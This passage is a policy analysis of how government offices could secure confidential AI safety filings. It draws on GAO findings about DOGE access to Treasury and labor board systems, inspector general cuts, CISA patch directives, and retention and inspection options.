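GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" to do the work and obtain the information, Bracken reported. It had received this kind of information from these and other agencies in earlier cybersecurity audits, and had kept it as confidential as the head of an agency is required to. The CFPB had already cited lawsuits in a separate dispute over GAO's review of its downsizing. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *GAO issues initial report addressing CFPB reorganization and downsizing efforts* (2026), GAO told the bureau then that litigation did not reduce GAO's right to the information or the bureau's duty to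 provide it.

GAO seems to have the stronger argument about who may request an audit, because FISMA requires GAO's head to evaluate agencies' security whether or not anyone in Congress requests it. The agencies' other complaints have more merit. Answering an auditor for 18 months takes staff time, which the CFPB in particular was short of, and an agency facing lawsuits over DOGE has reason to be careful about what it hands over.

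But some of the missing items were small and seem easy to provide. The Department of Education would not send the security rules signed by its sixth team member. The SEC had shown that one team member underwent a background check in 2017, but did not respond when GAO asked whether the result was favorable.

NOAA's position could matter for AI filings because NOAA and NIST both belong to the Commerce Department. If Commerce applied the same reasoning to NIST, minority-party lawmakers could not get GAO to examine how NIST's testers protect unreleased models. The majority party still could, but it may be reluctant to embarrass a president from its own party.

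Other parts of the government also withheld records about DOGE. For an August 2026 review of ethics and records training, GAO asked the Executive Office of the President for training records and financial disclosures and got no response. Ten agencies did not supply what GAO requested. Nine others gave information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training and only 18 had completed records management training, although some may have done so at their home agencies. An attorney at the federal health department told GAO that the department's position "has not changed" and that it wanted to close the matter, according to Washington Post reporting in the Daily Herald.

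These refusals concerned one politically charged subject, so they do not show that agencies are shutting out auditors in general. The SEC let Sikich carry out its yearly security evaluation during the same period. But the subject was who could open an agency's files, which is one of the first things an AI developer would want an auditor to establish.

### What GAO found at Treasury's payments bureau

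Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes most of the federal government's payments, did give auditors evidence. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) examined the access of two Treasury DOGE employees between January 20 and April 11, 2025. The bureau had fully implemented 5 of the 14 security controls GAO selected. One of the 14 did not apply because the DOGE team had made no changes to the systems.

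The first employee, whom GAO calls employee A, had no account on the payment systems. Bureau staff opened the systems and showed employee A whatever data the employee asked for. This "over the shoulder" access left no record in employee A's name, so the bureau could not list everything employee A had looked at.

Employee B had their own access and could view, copy and print data in three systems. The bureau also mistakenly let them change data in one of the systems for about a day. Several revisions to the access request had confused the administrator, and nobody checked that the access granted matched the access approved. GAO found no sign that employee B had changed anything.

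The bureau also skipped several ordinary precautions. Employee B never signed its security rules. Officials assumed they had, because staff are supposed to sign before they receive a laptop. Employee B also hadn't finished security training, because the bureau allowed 60 days for it and they resigned after about two weeks. The bureau held no exit interview to go over their duty to protect what they had seen.

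On January 30, 2025, employee B emailed an unencrypted file to two DOGE staff at another agency without approval. It listed the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that the US Agency for International Development had paid them. The bureau had software to catch personal data leaving its network, but had set it up mainly to watch for messages sent outside the government. Its daily email reviews also left out messages to other federal agencies. The bureau found the email only when it examined employee B's laptop after the employee had left.

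Treasury's lawyers said reviewing every such email would not be feasible, which is believable given the volume of payment data moving between agencies. The bureau considered the disclosure low risk because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses. It could not document whether its privacy officer had agreed, because the discussion took place by phone and the official had since retired.

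GAO made six recommendations. The bureau agreed with three and did not take a clear position on the others, partly because employee B worked for Treasury's headquarters, not the bureau. According to GAO, the bureau had implemented none of the six by September 2026, five months later.

### What GAO found at the labor relations board

The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and workers, also gave GAO records. Another report with the same main title, GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), covers two DOGE employees assigned to the board from April 16 to July 25, 2025. They requested access to seven personnel systems, and the board approved two of the requests. But the employees never picked up their laptops or activated their accounts, and GAO found no sign-ins in the board's logs for those dates.

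That clean result covers about 14 weeks. A member of the board's computer staff had alleged that DOGE staff gained unlawful access to the board's case files in March 2025 and allowed data to leave. GAO did not examine that period because the board's inspector general was already investigating. Someone who read only GAO's main finding could wrongly conclude that auditors had disproved the allegation.

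Even within the period it covered, GAO could not verify how much access the accounts had given, because the board deleted the accounts in August 2025. According to the board, one account would have let its owner edit user profiles, create accounts and delete documents. The employees had requested access to three of the other systems verbally, and the board had no record of what level of access they wanted.

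### Insiders with permission

The two reviews show that auditors have to approach authorized users differently from outsiders, because strong logins and encryption do little to stop people the agency has given access. Testers at the Bureau of Industry and Security had to guess passwords and avoid detection software, whereas employee B had a valid account and employee A needed only to ask.

The file that employee B emailed came from employee A, not through employee B's own account. Employee A had asked a member of the bureau's staff for it and forwarded it by email a day before employee B gained access to the bureau's two main payment processing systems. An auditor who checked only the permissions on those systems would have missed how employee B got the file, much as an audit of the OCC's filing systems would have missed the secrets in its email.

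SB 53 allows officials to share AI incident reports with other agencies, and they too may well send them by email. If the sending office monitors only messages to outsiders, as the payments bureau did, it could miss a report sent to an official who has no need to see it. An office with a few dozen AI filings could fix this more easily, because staff could review every message that contains one.

GAO could reach conclusions only where good records existed. It used sign-in logs to clear the labor board's two employees for the dates the logs covered, but it had no comparable record to check for employee A's viewing. An agency that lets officials read an AI company's risk summary on a colleague's screen should therefore record who saw it and when. It should also keep the settings of closed accounts until auditors no longer need them.

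Written approval rules also depend on officials feeling able to refuse requests. Government Executive (2026) reported that a top Treasury official lost their job after refusing to open the payment systems. It also reported court testimony from DOGE associates that pushing for high-level access was "operating procedure" for the group. Employee B received access before signing the security rules or finishing the training. Supporters of DOGE could argue that elected leaders are entitled to send people to look for waste, and that career staff should not be able to block them. That may justify giving someone access, but it doesn't explain why employee B received it before completing those steps.

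### The dismissals of inspectors general

Trump dismissed inspectors general by email on January 24, 2025. They included 11 of the 13 in Cabinet departments, according to *Oversight diminished* (2026) by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that has criticized the dismissals.

The emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Trump told reporters that replacing inspectors general was common, and the administration argued in court that the Constitution lets a president remove them. Ronald Reagan set some precedent in 1981 when he dismissed all the inspectors general he inherited, though he later rehired several. Critics answered that Congress had since required a president to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for a removal, so that an inspector general would not lose the job over an unwelcome report.

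Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington found that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons. She did not reinstate them, because Trump could have dismissed them again after 30 days. Under current law, a president who is angry with an inspector general can still remove them after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a written explanation.

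Inspectors general also have fewer staff. By the end of May 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Treasury's office had the deepest cut, 31 percent, just as the department was taking on the clearinghouse for software flaws. The cuts came during the administration's wider effort to reduce the federal workforce, which it has defended as a way to make government more efficient. On average, Congress has declined to cut these offices' funding.

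Cabinet departments' inspectors general are also publishing less. In the six months to March 2026, they issued an average of 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. The Partnership for Public Service links the decline to lost staff and the disruption since January 2025. But a government shutdown took up 43 of the 182 days in that period and could explain a good part of the decline. The figures also count a short report on one building the same as a review of a whole department.

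The law requires the yearly FISMA evaluations, so they should survive the cuts better than optional work such as simulated attacks. An office that has lost a third of its staff may keep producing the yearly rating but stop running the kind of test that revealed an undefended network at the Bureau of Industry and Security.

The remaining staff have so far continued to criticize their agencies. The Commerce Department's inspector general's office published its damaging findings on that bureau in June 2025, five months after the dismissals. Reports from Homeland Security have been slower to appear. The inspector general's summary for the six months to September 2025 took nine months to reach the public, a delay the office blamed on shutdowns. The next summary had not come out by mid-August 2026, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Inspectors general do not control the timing alone,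 because they must give each summary to the agency head, who then passes it to Congress and the public.

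## Ways to enforce findings and to limit what a breach exposes

Even an inspector general with a full staff and a secure job cannot order an agency to fix anything. CISA and Congress can put pressure on an agency that ignores its auditors, and a law could bar the agency from collecting AI filings until its computers pass a test. Agencies can also assume that some intruders will get in, and leave less for them to steal.

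### Orders from CISA

CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies, but not to the NSA's classified systems or the state offices in California and New York.

A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that government scans found on their internet-facing systems. GAO's *Information Technology* (2020) found that they fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 such flaws (69 percent) on time over four years. The rate reached 87 percent by 2017 and then fell, and officials blamed the decline partly on a 35-day government shutdown. These figures are fairly trustworthy because Homeland Security checked the repairs itself. For some other directives, the department relied on agencies' own reports, and it has since adopted a process for deciding which of them to verify.

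A 2021 directive sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers have already used, which CISA lists in a public catalog. By 2023, the share of these flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72 percent at federal agencies, according to *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley. It fell by only 31 percent among the state governments, local governments and infrastructure operators that CISA scans but can't command. CISA was judging its own program, but Bitsight (2024), a security-ratings company, also found federal agencies 63 percent more likely than other organizations to meet the deadlines. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for being late, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* (2026), so the directive seems to have worked without punishing anyone.

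An agency can comply with such an order and still be breached. CISA (2025) described intruders who entered a large civilian agency on July 11, 2024, through a flaw that had become public 11 days earlier. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on July 15. On July 24, while the agency still had time under the directive to install the patch, the intruders used the same flaw to enter a second server.

Executive Order 14409 required CISA to issue new directives within 30 days, according to the Federal Register. The resulting directive bases deadlines on four criteria: whether a flaw is exposed to the internet, is already being used by attackers, allows a fully automated attack, and gives attackers control of the system. Agencies must fix a flaw that meets all four within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. If that rule had applied in 2024 and the flaw had met all four criteria,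 a deadline counted from the catalog entry would have expired on July 18, which might have protected the second server but not the first.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can work that fast, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* (2026). CISA replies that agencies can save time on minor flaws. At one large agency it studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. Agencies have until December 7, 2026, to meet the new timelines, so nobody knows yet who is right. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its own new rules on flaws. Those rules matter because intruders have often broken in through suppliers.

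Directives work best on faults that many agencies share and that a scan can find. A scan would not have shown that the Bureau of Industry and Security's help desk gave an administrator's password to a stranger. An AI filing store would benefit more from a 2018 directive that requires Homeland Security to examine agencies' most important systems in depth. GAO found that Homeland Security completed only 61 of the 142 assessments required in fiscal year 2018 and 73 of 142 in 2019. The department later combined several assessments into one, added staff and planned to assess each top-tier system every three years. If CISA put an AI filing store in that tier, assessors would examine the store itself, which the yearly FISMA evaluation may never do.

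### Budgets and overdue recommendations

The *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) requires agencies to report outstanding recommendations from GAO and inspectors general with their yearly budget requests. Lawmakers can then see which recommendations an agency has not carried out before they vote on its funding. HHS's *FY 2025 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* lists 767 public recommendations that had been open for more than a year.

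GAO's *Audit Recommendations* (2023) found that 20 of 24 agencies generally included the information the law requires, although some wrote only that work was progressing. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the watchdog group POGO, applied a stricter test and found few agencies in full compliance three years after the law took effect.

It is harder to tell whether the reports speed up repairs. GAO (2026) counts about 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010 and says agencies have acted on about 3,300. But the count starts nine years before the law and doesn't show how long each repair took. Progress can be slow even on the recommendations GAO considers most urgent. Homeland Security had 39 priority recommendations on all subjects in May 2025 and carried out five over the next 14 months, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). GAO dropped two and added seven,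 returning the total to 39.

Another gap in the law is that the reports cover only public recommendations, so they can leave out sensitive ones about computer security. In January 2026, GAO (2026) identified 95 open recommendations for the State Department's chief information officer, 71 of which were sensitive. A lawmaker who relied on the department's public list would miss those 71, possibly including the most serious. The relevant committees could ask for them in private.

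Congress could withhold part of a program's funding until an auditor confirms that the agency has fixed a security weakness. It sometimes sets such conditions on troubled technology projects, but it has not done so for AI filings. Withholding money from the office that wants to use the filings would give its managers a reason to demand the fix, but cutting an understaffed agency's security budget would delay it.

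### A test before the first filing

A stronger rule would bar an agency from accepting any filing until the system that will hold it had passed an independent test. The closest existing rule protects tax records. The IRS gives other agencies access to federal tax information only after approving a report on how they will protect it, and an IRS office verifies that they meet the legal safeguards. The IRS can enforce this rule because it can withhold the data. But an approved report may not match the system it describes. The security plan for one network at the Bureau of Industry and Security described detection software that the network did not have, so a test for AI filings should include a simulated attack.

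The SEC came close to such a rule after the EDGAR intrusion. It had planned to collect monthly lists of investment funds' holdings, much of which it would keep confidential. In December 2017, SEC's *Investment Company Reporting Modernization* postponed the filings by nine months so that staff could finish reviewing EDGAR and test any changes. The larger funds still had to prepare the information, keep it in their own records and let SEC examiners see it there, which was less convenient for the SEC than receiving the filings. However, the SEC itself decided when EDGAR was ready, and no outside tester could have prolonged the delay.

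No AI law contains a rule like this. The federal testing program could adopt one fairly easily, since Executive Order 14409 already makes access to models subject to "appropriate" cybersecurity requirements, and a developer could ask for a test in its agreement. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to add one. Meanwhile, a developer could keep its full report and let officials read it on request, as the funds did.

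The main advantage of testing a system before it holds any filings is that nobody depends on it yet. OPM's director refused to shut down unauthorized systems partly because the agency's other work had to continue. New York's office could still test its system before the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

There are two serious objections to this rule. An agency whose leaders dislike the reporting law could avoid collecting anything by leaving its system unfit, so the rule would need a date after which inspections at the companies became compulsory. Some reports also can't wait, such as SB 53's 24-hour alerts about imminent danger to life, and officials should accept those even if their system is unfit.

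The tester would have to be independent of the agency. Writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed that federally funded research centers check the NSA's tests of AI models. The same centers could examine the computers that store the results.

### Older rules for dangerous technical information

The government already holds other companies' accounts of their own weak points, under rules that differ in what they protect against.

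The strictest of the three regimes covers Safeguards Information, which is unclassified material about how a nuclear plant protects itself, such as alarm layouts and plans for responding to an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules generally require a reader to have both a need to know and a background check that includes an FBI criminal-history search. Staff must lock the material away when they leave it unattended, and may process it only on computers that are not connected to a network open to unauthorized users. The rules apply to the plants and their contractors as well as the commission, whose inspectors also examine security on site.

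Keeping confidential filings on a few offline computers in a locked room would suit a small AI office well. The setup is cheap, and an intruder on the agency's main network could not reach the computers. However, it would take staff longer to compare documents or consult a colleague in another city, and the setup would do little to stop a dishonest employee with a key.

Chemical plants' security plans were protected as Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information. Only people with training and a need to know could read them, and the law exempted them from public-records requests. These rules dealt mostly with people, but the files were stored in an online tool that an intruder targeted in January 2024. By then the program had lapsed and companies had not filed for six months, and CISA still held up to 16 years of records.

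A 2002 law created the third regime, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, to persuade companies to tell the government voluntarily about weaknesses in, say, a power grid. The information is exempt from public-records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year. The law still lets GAO auditors see the material.

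This model fits the voluntary federal AI program better than the compulsory state filings. It also has a drawback for the public, because a company may be more candid only if officials promise not to use its words against it. Like most law on confidential filings, it mainly restrains the people who handle the information. Of the three regimes, the nuclear rules cover computer systems in the most detail.

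### Summaries, inspections and separate storage

California collects summaries instead of full assessments, so a breach would expose less, but officials also see less and have to trust the developer's choice of what to leave out.

Inspection at the company's premises could solve much of that problem. Officials would read the full assessment and test transcripts there, and the agency would store only its conclusions. The company's copy could still be stolen, but the agency would not hold a second one. So that the agency could detect later changes, the company could give it a cryptographic hash of each document, a short code calculated from the file. Changing one word would produce a different code, and nobody could reconstruct the document from the code.

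However, inspectors take notes and send emails, and hackers found banks' secrets in emails at the OCC. Inspectors of AI companies would need to write up sensitive findings on a computer that stays in the building. They would also need enough expertise to know what to ask for, which a new office like New York's may lack at first.

Regulators can also limit what a breach exposes by collecting information later. The SEC's *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-PORT* (2019) let funds file three monthly reports together, up to 60 days after each quarter ends. Most of the third report could then become public as soon as it arrived, and the other two were older and less useful to a thief. Funds still had to complete their records within 30 days of each month's end and give them to the SEC promptly on request. The SEC had acknowledged in 2016 that later filing would make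 the data less useful to its own staff.

Delay would protect some AI filings much better than others. Officials need a report of a software flaw before users have installed the patch, which is also when its theft would do the most harm. A finding about a dangerous capability may be as sensitive after 60 days as on the first day, so it is safer for officials not to take a copy at all.

If an agency keeps confidential filings, it can store them separately from its ordinary files and log every time someone opens them. The separation has to be real, unlike the separation between the Bureau of Industry and Security's networks. Logs don't stop a theft, but the agency can use them to identify which companies to warn. Maintaining them is harder than it sounds. In January 2026, the State Department still had an open GAO recommendation to fully meet the government's logging requirements.

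### How long to keep a filing

Suppose an agency receives 20 AI filings a month. It will eventually hold 1,200 if it keeps each one for five years, but 60 if it deletes each one after three months. The table also shows what an intruder could read by staying for 20 months, while another 400 filings arrive. The hackers had access to the OCC's email for about that long.

| Agency keeps each filing for | Exposed in a brief break-in | Exposed over 20 months |
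|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| One year | 240 | 640 |
| Three months | 60 | 460 |

Quick deletion reduces the loss by 95 percent in a brief break-in but by only 71 percent in a long one, because the intruder copies new filings before the agency deletes them. It is therefore a good defense against a thief who leaves quickly, but it must be combined with good monitoring to defend against a patient intelligence service. The benefit also disappears if copies survive in email or backups.

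Deleting filings makes the agency's own work harder. If developers send risk summaries every three months, an office that deleted each one after three months would usually have only one from each developer, and could not see whether a risk had grown since the previous summary. If a company reported a similar incident every six months, the office would have deleted each report before the next arrived, so its records would not show that the incidents were recurring.

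Auditors would lose evidence too. GAO spent 18 months reviewing DOGE's access to agency systems. In that time, the office would have deleted every filing it held at the start, and nobody could check whether officials had ignored a warning in one of them. GAO had a smaller version of this problem when the labor relations board deleted its DOGE accounts. Federal agencies also can't choose a short retention period on their own, because they may destroy records only on a schedule the National Archives has approved.

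A reasonable compromise is for the agency to delete the text of a filing but keep an index that records who filed, when, what kind of report it was, what officials did about it and who opened it. The company would keep the full document, and the index would hold its hash. SB 53 already requires a developer that removes sensitive passages from a published safety document to keep the unredacted version for five years. Extending that duty to confidential filings would preserve the history without putting all of it on a government server. However, a company could go out of business or lose its files, perhaps when a regulator needs them.

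### The dispute over central stores

People who want governments to receive detailed reports argue that officials can't act on a danger they don't know about. Narayan raises this concern about models that developers use only in-house, and the senior NSA official who wants access to "all" AI models goes further. The case for detail is strongest for software flaws, because the Treasury clearinghouse can't help anyone patch a flaw from a summary that leaves out where it is.

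A central store, however, might attract thieves. The Congressional Research Service raised this concern in 2026 without opposing collection, and it applies equally to the platform on which Narayan wants states to share their reports. The OPM theft shows how bad a breach can be when an agency keeps its most sensitive records in bulk.

Other proposals would make more of this information public. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* that large developers publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their tests, with sensitive passages removed. SB 53 requires much of this, and from 2027 California's Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not identify the companies. Liu wants NIST to publish the criteria by which the government picks "trusted partners" for early access to powerful models. A breach can't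 expose what is already public, and outside researchers can check it for mistakes. But developers can't safely publish an unpatched flaw or the steps that got a model to help with a weapon, and they have a commercial motive to call other things sensitive too.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all filings alike. Safety frameworks and incident counts can mostly be public. The clearinghouse needs full details of a software flaw immediately, but it can delete many of them once users have patched. Officials can read findings about dangerous capabilities at the company, and use a model remotely without holding its weights. This would leave much less confidential material to protect, though it would still include some of the most urgent secrets. The approach would also depend on companies showing inspectors everything.

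Supporters of detailed reporting have most reason to object to that last condition. A regulator with its own copy can reread an old report after an accident and notice what the company played down, whereas an inspector who saw the document only once had to know what to look for at the time. If a developer has already misled its regulator, the case for taking full copies is much stronger, even at some risk of theft.
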